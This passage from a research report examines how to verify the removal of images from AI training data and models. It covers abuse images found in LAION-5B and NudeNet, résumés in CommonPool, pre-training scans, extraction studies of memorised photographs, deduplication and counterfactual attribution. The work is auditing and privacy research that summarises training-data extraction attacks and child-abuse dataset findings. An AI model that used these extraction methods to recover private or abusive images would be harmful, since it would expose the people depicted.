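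Cleaning the old copies was harder because dataset repositories record every change, so deleting only the abuse links would have published a list of them, as Thiel pointed out to Hendrix. LAION avoided this by removing the 2,236 links together with tens of millions of others. Someone with an old copy compares it with Re-LAION-5B and deletes every entry missing from the new version, along with any pictures downloaded through those entries, without learning which ones led to abuse images.

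This secrecy protects the victims but limits what an auditor can check. An auditor can confirm that an old copy no longer contains anything outside Re-LAION-5B. To check that LAION removed every entry on its partners' lists, the auditor would need those lists.

### What "known links" leaves out

LAION calls Re-LAION-5B "thoroughly cleaned of known links to suspected CSAM". The links are "suspected" because LAION inspected none of the pictures, and "known" because they matched its partners' lists. The claim therefore does not cover an image that an analyst first identified in August 2024. The result also depends on how much of its list a partner shares. When the Internet Watch Foundation expanded its list from 1.5 million hashes to 2.2 million, matches rose from 11 to 18.

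LAION used cryptographic hashes, so it could not find altered copies of the listed files either. A resized copy of a known abuse image would have stayed in the dataset unless its own hash was on a list or the broader filter removed it. Thiel's hashes may have covered some of these copies, because he had searched with PhotoDNA.

LAION treats 2,236 as an upper bound on the links to potential abuse images known to its partners. It estimates that about 1,228 of these links were already dead, and argues from the upper bound that claims of many thousands are wrong. The bound holds only for exact copies of listed files. Stanford counted 3,226 suspected images, so LAION's hash matching probably missed some of them, though not all were necessarily abuse images.

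The overlap between the lists gives a rough estimate of how many abuse images they all missed. Thiel's hashes matched about 625 of the 1,147 entries that the two charities' hashes matched, or 54 per cent. If his hashes covered the same share of all the abuse images in the dataset, the total would be about 3,100, some 900 more than LAION removed by hash. This estimate could be too high because some of the pictures on Thiel's list may not show abuse, or too low because his search relied partly on the same organisations' knowledge, which would make the overlap larger than expected by chance.

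No charity keeps a list of hashes for the ordinary pictures, such as party photographs, that most people want removed. The closest parallel in LAION's clean-up is a set of 399 links from Human Rights Watch to pictures that might reveal private information about children. LAION could confirm only some of them but removed every link that matched. Somebody had to find those pictures one by one, and LAION's announcement mentions no search for other copies.

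### Downloaded copies, derived datasets and trained models

Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset's images possessed abuse material unless they had taken "extraordinary measures" to avoid it. He advised people who had built their own training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or have intermediaries clean them, according to Fortune (2023).

Datasets from the same source pose a similar problem. Hong and colleagues report that the makers of DataComp CommonPool acknowledge that it overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. Removing an entry from LAION-5B does not remove it from CommonPool, so CommonPool's makers would have to run their own search.

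Re-LAION-5B also left existing models unchanged. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew most of the criticism. The company Runway released it, and its collaborator Stability AI told The Register that it disagreed with the release. Stability AI also said that it had trained its own models on a filtered subset of LAION-5B, but would not clarify whether it had known of the abuse images. Thiel's finding makes it likely that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on some of these images, but does not establish which ones.

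The effect of the abuse images on the model is harder to judge. In the report, as quoted by 404 Media, Thiel wrote that the images "likely" influence the model, but not necessarily by much, since it can already combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sexual activity. Thiel was more worried about repeated copies because they reinforce the images of particular victims, which fits the evidence that models are far more likely to memorise duplicated pictures.

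Thiel's report gives advice on both altering and hosting existing models. Thiel recommended that platforms stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had no added safety measures, and he told Hendrix that there were probably thousands of models based on that version. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* similarly recommends that developers and hosting sites remove models that were trained on abuse material or can produce it.

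Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on the model-sharing site Hugging Face for another eight months. Runway removed it on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION released the cleaned dataset. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes a Runway statement calling the removal a "planned deprecation" of models the company no longer maintained. The quoted part does not mention the dataset. AI safety experts writing in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) had been asking why the model was still available and thought their questions had prompted the removal.

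Users had downloaded the model from Hugging Face more than 6 million times in the month before, according to IEEE Spectrum. Another site still offered it, along with hundreds of models derived from it. Withdrawing a model makes it harder for new users to find, but doesn't change its weights, and anyone with a copy can keep using it.

### NudeNet and CommonPool

In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported a similar finding about NudeNet, a set of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build nudity detectors. Using image matching and manual review, the Centre's analysts found nearly 680 images, about one in a thousand, that they knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful material showing minors. More than 120 of these showed victims whom authorities had identified or the analysts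 already knew. The analysts did not search for abuse images that were new to them, so the total is a minimum too.

NudeNet had been available since June 2019, and it contains the pictures themselves, so everyone who downloaded the full set received the abuse images. After a removal notice from the Canadian Centre, the identified images were no longer available from the website that had distributed the set. The Canadian Centre found more than 250 academic works that cited NudeNet or used either the dataset or a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it reviewed, 13 had used the dataset and 29 the classifier. A takedown notice to the website does not affect the copies those 13 projects already held or the classifier.

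Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool by random sampling, which the Stanford team could not do. They downloaded 0.1 per cent of the dataset, 12.8 million entries, and looked for personal information. A keyword search for résumés and cover letters found 3,634 downloadable images. They judged 805 legible and genuine, and confirmed through online profiles or news reports that 168 of those described real people. From this, they estimate that the full dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents. They treat this as a lower bound, because their keywords missed some résumés and not everyone has a public profile.

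The audit also found that 20 of the 168 résumés appeared on more than one image-hosting site. Hong and colleagues traced one document with a US social security number to a social media account in the person's own name, but the copy in CommonPool came from a different site. Deleting the original post would have left that copy online. Auditors can also examine less of a dataset as its links stop working. By April 2025, 21.4 per cent of the links in the sample failed to download.

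Random sampling works well for résumés because CommonPool contains so many. A 0.1 per cent sample of the original LAION-5B would have contained, on average, only about one of the 1,008 validated abuse images. If 100 unlisted abuse images had survived the clean-up, a sample of that size would miss all of them about 90 per cent of the time. If the sample did contain one, the auditor would still need a way to recognise it.

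### Scanning data before training

Some developers now search for abuse images before they train a model, which avoids having to remove them from the weights later. Amazon wrote in its transparency report for 2025 that it had scanned billions of items from the public web and flagged 1,098,047 as possible abuse material. It removed all of them before training and reported them to NCMEC. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 and found that the other 99.6 per cent were false matches.

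Amazon deliberately chose a loose threshold, which a spokesperson called "over-inclusive" in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon lost less than 0.06 per cent of its training data to false matches, even if it scanned only two billion items. The harm came from reporting the matches before anyone had reviewed them. According to Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, NCMEC told the Stanford researcher that the reports included neither the files nor their hashes. NCMEC therefore could not check the matches or trace where the pictures had come from. Amazon has since retracted 1,093,671 reports and given NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed images. A developer can avoid this problem by deleting every loose match but reporting only those that a reviewer has confirmed.

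Other companies have disclosed much less. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic told Bloomberg, whose story The Star carried, that they scan their training data for abuse images. Google and OpenAI said they had reported possible abuse images to NCMEC, Anthropic said it had reported none from its training data, and Meta did not comment on whether it had found any. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts more than 12,000 reports in 2025, excluding Amazon's, of abuse material that companies said they had found in training data.

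These counts are hard to compare without knowing how much data each company scanned, which hash lists it used and how loosely it matched. A company that reports no matches may have clean data, or it may have used a strict threshold that missed altered copies. The hash lists are large but limited to images that analysts have already reviewed. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

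Amazon's figures are unusually detailed, but they measure only false matches. Its scan caught the 4,376 confirmed images, and the report gives no estimate of how many it missed. Amazon writes that it has since "substantially" reduced its false-positive rate. If it did so by tightening the threshold, the scan will now miss more altered copies. Adding human review before reporting would not have that effect. Amazon could estimate its miss rate by adding harmless pictures to its hash list, planting altered copies of them in the data and counting how many the scan finds.

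## Attempts to draw training images out of models

Removing images from a dataset does not change models already trained on it, so researchers have to test those models separately. The most direct way to test whether a model can reproduce its training images is an extraction study, in which researchers search the model's outputs for close copies of those images.

### What an extraction study measures

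Nasr and colleagues count a training image as extracted only if a method produced a copy of it without being given the image. They measure the distance between pictures a and b as √(Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² ÷ d), where each picture is a list of d colour values between 0 and 1. For Stable Diffusion, they count a picture as a copy if this distance is at most 0.15. Saving a picture as a fairly compressed JPEG changes it by only about 0.02, so a limit of 0.15 allows some visible differences.

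A fixed distance limit does not work for every kind of picture. Nasr and colleagues also trained small models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny images. Nearly all the outputs within 0.05 of a training image were plain blue skies or green landscapes, which resemble many training images equally. They therefore counted an output from these models as a copy only if it was unusually close to one training image compared with that image's nearest neighbours.

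Researchers also have to choose which images to look for and how many outputs to generate. Nobody can try every caption in a set of hundreds of millions, so they usually start with the images that the model is most likely to have memorised. The resulting count of copies covers only those images and does not estimate how much of the whole training set the model has memorised.

### The most-duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's data

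In 2023, Nasr and colleagues took the 350,000 most-duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from the caption of each, 175 million in all. They suspected memorisation when at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical to one another, because a model composing new pictures should produce a different one each time. They then compared these pictures with the training images, confirming 94 copies with a numerical measure of similarity and raising the total to 109 by eye, or about one in 3,200 of the training images tried. Photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject made up 58 per cent of the copies.

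Most of the copied images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. The woman's forty copies may still put her at risk, because a study that looks only at the most-duplicated images will find few of the memorised images that have fewer copies. Nasr and colleagues also tried to recover the images least like the rest of the data. They recovered none of 10,000 from Stable Diffusion, but 3 of 500 from Imagen, a Google generator with more than twice as many weights. Each of those three appeared only once in Imagen's training data.

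Imagen also reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most-duplicated images in its training data. That is a far higher rate than Stable Diffusion's, but part of the gap may come from the choice of images, since Imagen's top 1,000 are likely to be more heavily duplicated than the top 350,000 used to test Stable Diffusion.

Duplication is therefore a major cause of memorisation but not the only one. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, a theoretical analysis, relates memorisation to the number of training images that lie close to a given image. Isolated training images dominate what the model generates in regions where there are few others, which may explain the three images from Imagen. Some images also seem easier to memorise whatever the model. Nasr and colleagues compared the CIFAR-10 images memorised by their diffusion models with those memorised by an older type of generator and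 found 244 in common, when about 10 would be expected by chance.

### Repeating the result on other models

The 2023 study took so much computation that it was hard for others to check. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found a similar number of exact copies with several orders of magnitude less computation, and published the code and captions. Exact copies were more common when the caption was repeated along with the picture. The party photograph's forty copies have different captions, so the risk may be lower than for forty copies with the same caption.

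Webster also described a kind of copy that the earlier study had missed. An online shop may show dozens of pictures of the same furnished room that differ only in the carpet. A model trained on these pictures can reproduce the room almost exactly and change only the carpet. Webster calls these outputs template copies.

The table shows the copies Webster found in six models. A copy of "another picture" matches a training image other than the one whose caption Webster entered.

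| Model | Near-duplicates removed before training? | Exact copies | Exact copies of another picture | Template copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| OpenJourney | No | 73 | 14 | 29 |
| Realistic Vision | No | 90 | 15 | 32 |

Models trained on deduplicated data produced far fewer exact copies but still produced template copies. (Webster writes that Stable Diffusion 2 gave no exact copies, but the results list four.) The comparison probably understates how much DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney had memorised, because Webster tested them with captions that had looked promising on Stable Diffusion 1 and would have missed images that only those models had memorised.

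OpenJourney and Realistic Vision are versions of Stable Diffusion 1 that other developers trained further. Both still reproduced images that the original had memorised, and Realistic Vision produced more exact copies than the original did. A model can therefore reproduce a photograph even if the developers who trained it further never used that photograph.

All these counts depend on the matching rule, just as a search of the training data does. Webster's rule rejected some obvious copies because the model had cropped or slightly distorted the picture.

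### Removing duplicates before training

If duplicates cause much of the memorisation, a developer can reduce it by removing them before training. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) reports one of the best results. OpenAI gave an early model 50,000 captions from its training data and found that a few hundred of the outputs were copies of training images. Almost all were simple graphics, and every one had near-duplicates in the data, such as the same clock drawn at different times of day.

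OpenAI then looked for groups of similar images and kept one from each. Comparing every pair would have taken too long, so it sorted the images into clusters and compared only those in the same cluster. In a test on part of the data, it found 85 per cent of the duplicate pairs by sorting the images once, and 97 per cent by combining the results of five different sortings. Removing the duplicates cut the dataset by almost a quarter. Human judges slightly preferred pictures from the model trained on the smaller dataset to those from a model trained on the full one.

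When OpenAI tried the same 50,000 captions again, it found no copies, even after comparing each output with the entire training set. That is strong evidence of a large improvement. But if the captions were a random sample, the true rate could still be as high as 6 copies per 100,000 outputs, at 95 per cent confidence. OpenAI's training set held hundreds of millions of images, and entering 100 million captions once each would produce about 6,000 copies at that rate.

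The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 also measured the effect of deduplication in 2024. They trained one small model on data without exact duplicates and another on data from which they had also removed near-duplicates using SSCD, Meta's copy detector. They then followed Nasr and colleagues' design, generating 500 images for each of 350,000 captions. Removing near-duplicates cut the number of potentially memorised images about fivefold. The developers counted captions that produced at least ten nearly identical images, which is a sign of memorisation but not proof.

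A fivefold cut would still leave about 22 of the 109 copies from Stable Diffusion. The reduction can also be much smaller. When Nasr and colleagues deduplicated CIFAR-10 and trained a new model, the number of copies among about a million outputs fell only from 1,280 to 986. They expected deduplication to work better on large web datasets, where duplicates were more strongly linked to extraction.

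Deduplication also doesn't fulfil a removal request, because it deliberately keeps one picture from each group. Even perfect deduplication would delete thirty-nine copies of the party photograph and keep one. The model would be less likely to reproduce the photograph, but the company would still hold it and would still have trained on it.

### Copies of part of a picture

Comparing whole pictures can miss a copied person in front of a new background. *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* reports that existing methods for detecting and reducing memorisation did significantly worse when the model had memorised only part of an image. In *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Di, Lu and colleagues (2026) used software to split each picture into its main subject and its background, then compared each part separately. They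 argue that a copied background pattern may be harmless, while a copied subject can be a protected artwork or something that identifies a person.

They tested the existing measures on 1,500 hand-labelled outputs. SSCD scored a partial copy above an unrelated picture about 99 per cent of the time. But at the thresholds that earlier studies used, it classified only 66 per cent of these pictures correctly. The measure that Di and colleagues preferred classified 65 per cent correctly at its usual thresholds. Much of the problem is therefore the choice of threshold, which an auditor can change.

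Di and colleagues then generated pictures from 500 captions that Webster had linked to memorised images. They compared every output with all the memorised images they could still download, not only the one that belonged to the caption. Many captions produced copies of several images, with up to 17 copied in a caption's 20 outputs. The images copied from the same caption usually had a common subject, such as one flooring company's products.

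An auditor who enters the party photograph's caption and compares the outputs only with that photograph will miss copies of other pictures. The model might also produce the photograph in response to the caption of a different picture from the same party.

Several methods try to remove memorised images by permanently changing the weights. Di and colleagues found that most of the methods they tested eliminated over 90 per cent of whole-picture copies and most of the copied backgrounds, but left copies of the main subject. For the woman, this is the worst part to leave behind, because she is the main subject. Di and colleagues' own method, which treats related captions as a group, scored 0.83 on their scale of effectiveness, against 0.67 to 0.79 for the others, but it also left some exact copies.

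*Broken Memories* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a memorisation rate of 0.0 per cent for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The method adds about 0.01 seconds and intervenes while the model is generating a picture, so like an output filter it leaves the weights unchanged. The choice of test images can also make a method look better than it is. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) points out that many of the 500 standard captions now produce only a weak resemblance to the training images, especially in Stable Diffusion 2. Averaging over these easy cases hides failures on the images that a model has memorised most strongly, so an auditor should ask for the result on those images alone.

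### Newer image generators

Much of this research still uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, which came out in 2022. Di and colleagues say this is because no one has published a set of memorised images for newer models. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) reports a similar shortage for SDXL, a larger successor, so the researchers created test cases by training SDXL further on 51 of the images that Webster had found.

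The results for newer models are encouraging but limited. Di and colleagues gave the 500 old captions to Stable Diffusion 3 and saw little memorisation. They acknowledge that the captions may be the wrong ones for this model, because each version may have memorised different images.

In *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025, revised June 2026), Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 short descriptions of everyday products, and 43 of the 108 descriptions produced template copies. Some outputs showed real people who had modelled the products, although the descriptions named nobody. Ordinary users can trigger such copies by accident. The researchers also took 35 short requests from public logs, all containing phrases they already knew to be risky, and 15 produced copies.

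Yarkoni and colleagues also found some near-copies in Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux Schnell and Midjourney v6.1, though fewer than in older models. They give examples but do not estimate a rate. Stable Diffusion 3.5 sometimes reproduced only a trace of a training image, such as a person in the same pose. They could recognise the trace because an older model had reproduced the whole image. An auditor without that earlier output might have concluded that the model retained nothing of the image.

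Stable Diffusion 1.4 may have memorised more than the early studies found. In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) recovered memorised stock photographs and watermarks that the model rarely produces in ordinary use, without knowing any captions or having access to the training data. Earlier work had already found some of this material. Their test requires control over the generation process, which an auditor would not have with a service that accepts only text.

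### What an empty search means

Suppose an auditor enters one prompt 500 times, compares every output with the party photograph and finds no copy. If each output has a probability p of being a copy, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula for text. The chance falls to 5 per cent when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/500), or about 0.6 per cent, so the 95 per cent upper bound on that prompt's reproduction rate is about six copies in every thousand outputs. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 outputs with no copy among them.

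The bound is weaker if the auditor does not have the photograph and has to look for repeated outputs instead. Nasr and colleagues' rule requires at least 10 of 500 outputs to be nearly identical. A prompt that returned a copy 1 per cent of the time would produce about five, and an auditor using the rule would miss it about 97 per cent of the time. An empty result therefore does not rule out a rate of up to about 3 per cent. This matters in practice because Yarkoni and colleagues found some copies that appeared fewer than ten times, and some only once.

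Neither bound applies to other prompts. The photograph could be absent from 500 outputs for "summer party" but appear regularly when the prompt is the caption of one of its forty copies. The auditor may not know those captions, and nobody can list every request that users might make.

Researchers who study language models have started to include the number of tries in their definitions of extraction. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) replaces the yes-or-no test with the probability of getting a given passage within n tries. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) proposes calling a passage extractable only if there is evidence that the model memorised it and a fixed procedure can produce it within a realistic number of tries. The model has memorised much more text than passes this test. One memorised passage would take nearly seven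 times the age of the universe to produce at a thousand tries a second.

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, describe how Meta's Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of the first Harry Potter book from a short opening snippet. The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data. They conclude that successful extraction is evidence of memorisation, but that a failed attempt does not rule it out. Extraction from image models is also incomplete. In Nasr and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, membership inference identified 71 per cent of training images at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, while extraction recovered only about 2.5 per cent of the dataset.

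### Extraction and the four claims

A confirmed copy of the party photograph refutes the likeness claim as well as the reproduction claim if the woman is recognisable in it.

A copy can also refute the data claim if the company trained the model after the clean-up, because it shows that the photograph, or something almost identical, was still in the data. A copy from an older model does not show that any files remain on the company's disks. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) makes the same inference for text, where claiming to have extracted a passage also means claiming that it was in the training data. The match has to be close enough to make memorisation by far the most plausible explanation. For the party photograph, the auditor would have to rule out the friend's second picture, taken half a second later, as the source. The copy would then also be strong evidence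 against the weights claim.

A search that finds nothing cannot confirm any of the four claims. It is especially weak evidence for the weights claim, because most training images cannot be extracted even from an unaltered model. The auditor can learn more by running the same test on the old model. If the old model returned the photograph in 30 of 500 outputs and the new one returned it in none, the company has made the photograph harder to extract, although a filter or a narrow adjustment could have the same effect as removal. If neither model returned it, the test cannot distinguish successful unlearning from no unlearning.

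## Comparisons with models that never saw the content

If neither the old model nor the new one reproduces the party photograph, the auditor still cannot tell whether the company removed it. The auditor also needs a reference model that was never trained on the photograph. The company could train one without the forty copies, then give it and the old model the same prompt and starting noise. If the two training runs were otherwise identical, any difference between the resulting pictures comes from the photograph.

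Comparing a model with one that never saw the content is the cleanest test of what removal changes, but few people can afford it. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) studied how many pictures of a person or art style a generator needs before it can imitate them. They write that the best method would be to train a series of models on different numbers of pictures. They estimated that this would cost about $10 million for a single person or style with 100,000 available pictures, so they used a cheaper method.

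Keeping everything else equal is also hard, because training is partly random. In a small experiment, Dai and Gifford (*Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, 2024) gave every model the same initial weights and the same order of pictures. They also replaced the removed picture with a black image, so that the other pictures kept their places in the order.

### Switching off the parts that saw a picture

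In their later study, published in *Nature Communications* in August 2026, Dai and Gifford made the comparison without retraining. They built each generator as an ensemble of diffusion models, each trained separately on a different selection of the data. At every generation step, the system averages the models' predictions of the noise in the picture. To remove a training picture, the researchers switch off every model that trained on it and generate again with the rest.

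The parts assigned to each picture must be chosen so that removing one picture never removes another. With four parts and two assigned to each picture, six pictures can each have a different pair. Switching off parts 1 and 2 completely removes the picture assigned to that pair, while every other picture still has at least one working part that trained on it. Twenty parts, with ten assigned to each picture, allow 184,756 combinations, enough for the 162,770 images in the study's largest training set.

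The researchers can also assign a group of pictures to the same parts and remove them as a group. They call whatever they remove together a unit. In 16 of their 24 ensembles a unit was one image, in six it was all the images of one person, and in two it was all the works of one artist.

The removal is exact in the sense that no remaining part ever trained on the unit. But the ensemble has also lost half its parts, so it differs from what the company would get by retraining all twenty without that unit. The method also depends on knowing the units in advance. If the company had treated the forty copies of the party photograph as forty separate units, each part would have about a one in a trillion chance of having trained on none of them, and removing all forty would switch off the entire ensemble. To avoid this, the company would have to find and group the copies before training, as with SISA,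 the sharding method. In their 2024 paper, Dai and Gifford list as a limitation that they did not study the removal of several sources at once.

### The counterfactual radius

Take one generated picture, y. For each unit i in the training data, the researchers remove that unit and generate again with the same prompt and noise, which gives a new picture yᵢ. The counterfactual radius is the largest distance between the original and any of these alternatives:

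CR(y) = max over i of d(y, yᵢ)

Here d measures how much two pictures differ. Dai and Gifford mainly used two such measures, the distance between pixel values and a distance computed by OpenCLIP, a neural network that compares what pictures show. A large radius means at least one unit made a real difference to the picture. If the radius is small, no single unit did, and the researchers call the picture unattributable.

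They measured the radius for 25 to 100 pictures from each ensemble and found that the average followed an inverse power law, roughly c ÷ Nᵏ, where N is the number of training images and c and k are positive constants. Each tenfold increase in the data therefore divides the average radius by the same factor, a decline they call attribution decay. The power law accounted for 85 per cent of the variation between ensembles for pixel distance (R² = 0.85) and 59 per cent for the OpenCLIP distance. The amount of data is a good guide to the radius but not the only influence on it. Pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing, for instance, lost attributability at different rates.

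The decline could have been a side effect of the ensemble design. To check, Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 ordinary models on images of handwritten digits. One model was trained on a set of 256 images, another on a set of 1,024, and each of the other 1,280 on one of those sets with a single image left out. The radius was again significantly smaller for the larger set.

The radius shrank as the set grew even when Dai and Gifford kept the removed fraction constant, by dividing the digits into 96 blocks and removing one block at a time. The shrinking fraction that one image makes up of a larger set therefore does not fully explain the result. The radius also shrank when they showed every image to the model the same number of times, when they used text prompts, and when they measured distance with two other networks.

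The evidence is better for single images and people than for artists. Only two ensembles used artists as units. One trained on 1,336 works and the other on 50,000, and the works came from different collections.

The ensemble design may also make one unit look more influential than it is. Removing any unit switches off half the parts, which can change the generated image even if the unit had no effect. Parts trained on more data probably produce more similar outputs, so switching off half of them would change the image less. Some of the measured decline may come from this growing similarity. The 1,282 ordinary models do not have this problem, but they cover only tiny datasets of digits.

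Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, ran a more drastic comparison using ordinary diffusion models. They split a collection of face photographs, filtered for duplicates, into two non-overlapping sets, trained a model on each, and started both models from the same noise. With up to 100 photographs per set, each model reproduced its own training pictures. With 100,000, the two models generated nearly identical faces that no longer resembled those in either training set. Replacing the entire training set at that size barely changed the output, so it is unsurprising that removing one image or person from a large set has little effect.

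### What this means for the party photograph

Suppose the auditor asks for "a summer party" before and after the company's clean-up and gets almost the same picture. The company may have done nothing. It may also have retrained faithfully without the forty copies, because the picture never depended on them. An observation is useful evidence only if it is more likely under one of these explanations than the other. When removing the photograph barely changes the outputs, the ratio

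P(outputs | photograph removed) ÷ P(outputs | photograph kept)

is close to 1, and the auditor learns almost nothing. Small differences might add up over a very large number of outputs, but the auditor could recognise them only by knowing what a never-trained reference would produce.

The same result can make an honest company look dishonest, because the model may still generate a picture much like the one the woman complained about even after the company has faithfully removed it. In Dai and Gifford's ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks, the training picture closest to one output was *View of Castel Gandolfo* by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones. When they removed every work by Jones and generated the output again, it was largely unchanged. But in the ensemble trained on 1,336 works, the closest match to another output was a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier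 van der Weyden, and removing Campin's works changed that output significantly.

The researchers used such cases to measure how often resemblance is misleading. Let p₁ be the probability that an output's closest training picture stays the same after they remove the unit containing that picture, and p₂ the probability that it stays the same after they remove another unit at random. Their false attribution rate is p₁ ÷ p₂. Dividing by p₂ corrects for changes unrelated to the removed picture. The rate rose with the size of the training set. In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), the law professor James Grimmelmann concludes that courts will need other ways to tell copying from coincidence.

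Text models show a similar effect. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes an experiment with passages that a language model could complete word for word. Every training text that shared a chosen number of consecutive words with those passages was removed, and the model was retrained. It still completed some of the passages exactly. Some had survived in the data as near-copies with shorter overlaps, the text equivalent of a missed copy, and others were so predictable that the model could work them out. An auditor could not tell from such a completion alone whether the model had trained on a near-copy or predicted the passage.

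### Why models still copy some pictures

These results suggest that no single image matters to a model's output. That seems to conflict with the extraction studies, in which Stable Diffusion reproduced photographs from its training data almost exactly.

The studies reached different results partly because they looked at different pictures. The power law describes the average radius of ordinary outputs, while Carlini and colleagues, in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), searched for exceptions among the most-duplicated images. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that large commercial models can produce near-copies, at a rate of about one in a million outputs. Their main experiment measured at most 2,400 pictures, so at that rate the chance of finding even one near-copy would be about 0.24 per cent.

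Duplicates also affect what "unattributable" means. Even a perfect copy of the party photograph would be unattributable if each of the forty files were counted as a separate unit, but probably not if all forty were counted as one. Dai and Gifford suspect that attribution decays because training data are full of redundant information. They add that deduplication, which usually reduces memorisation, might therefore make outputs easier to attribute.

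Most outputs of a large model don't depend on any particular picture, but a small number depend heavily on one picture or a group of copies. For those outputs, a comparison with a model that never saw the content is informative. Suppose the training data contained forty copies of a party photograph. If the old model reproduces the photograph and a reference model trained without all forty copies does not, the difference is strong evidence of what the copies contributed. However, if the company missed some copies when removing them, both models may reproduce the photograph.

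It is less certain how far these experiments apply to commercial models. The largest training set in Dai and Gifford's study is 636 times the size of the smallest, and LAION-5B is 36,000 times larger than their largest. The power law may not hold at that scale. An ensemble may also copy less than a single model would, because at every step it averages in predictions from parts that were not trained on the picture.

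The length of training matters too. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) describes two models trained on separate sets of only 2,048 faces. Early in training they generated nearly identical pictures, and only later did they begin to memorise their training images. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) gives a reason to expect attribution decay in commercial models. In theory, the training time needed for memorisation grows in proportion to dataset size, and the paper conjectures that in most practical cases it exceeds any reasonable training budget. That argument applies to the dataset as a whole, but a photograph with forty copies comes up forty times in each pass, so the model could plausibly memorise it long before a picture that occurs once.

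Matching outputs don't prove that two models are the same, either. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) also compared models trained on separate sets of faces. With enough data, the models agreed when they started from heavy noise, which is how they generate a new picture, but diverged when they started from nearly clean pictures. A company's model could therefore match the reference model's ordinary outputs even though its weights still carry traces of the photograph. An auditor with white-box access could test the model on nearly clean pictures, but someone who can only enter prompts usually could not.

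### How many pictures make a likeness

Removing the party photograph does not necessarily remove the model's ability to depict the woman. Verma and colleagues estimated how many training images a model needs before it can imitate a person or an art style. They chose 400 celebrities, 400 politicians and two sets of 400 art styles, and generated 1,000 pictures of each with three versions of Stable Diffusion. They counted the training images that actually showed each person or style, because on average only 60 per cent of the images with a matching caption did. When they sorted the results by this count, the generated pictures' resemblance to the real person or style rose sharply at between 200 and 600 images, depending on the model and the subject.

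Verma and colleagues call this ability imitation, as distinct from memorisation. Forty copies of one photograph could be enough for a model to memorise it, but they are far fewer than the estimated number needed to depict the woman in new scenes. If those copies are her only pictures in the data, the model probably could not draw her by name even before the company removed anything, so a failed attempt afterwards would not show whether the removal worked. If the data also contain a thousand captioned pictures of her, removing the party photograph barely affects the model's ability to depict her.

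The threshold is a rough guide, because Verma and colleagues compared different people within existing models instead of retraining a model with more or fewer pictures of the same person. They had to assume that people are interchangeable for this purpose, that nothing else affects both the number of pictures and the resemblance, and that every picture of a person contributes equally to what the model learns. The last assumption clearly fails for copies, because forty copies of one photograph show the person from only one angle and in one light. The estimate also comes from celebrities, politicians and artists who are named in captions. A private person with 300 uncaptioned pictures might be hard to generate by name and still appear in an output.

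Dai and Gifford, by contrast, could remove all images of a person without much effect on the output, but they measured whether a generated face depended on any one person in the training data. Verma and colleagues asked for specific people by name, and a name probably draws much more heavily on the pictures captioned with it. Dai and Gifford argue that attribution decay protects the privacy of people in the data. That may be true of an anonymous generated face, but it does little to protect someone whose name produces a recognisable portrait.

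### Removing a whole subject from the data

A developer could try to remove an ability by deleting every picture of a subject before training. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach with pictures of children. Deleting known abuse images is not enough to stop a generator from producing new ones because, as Thiel also noted, a model can combine subjects it learned separately. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that include sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations, but before this paper nobody had tested whether this works.

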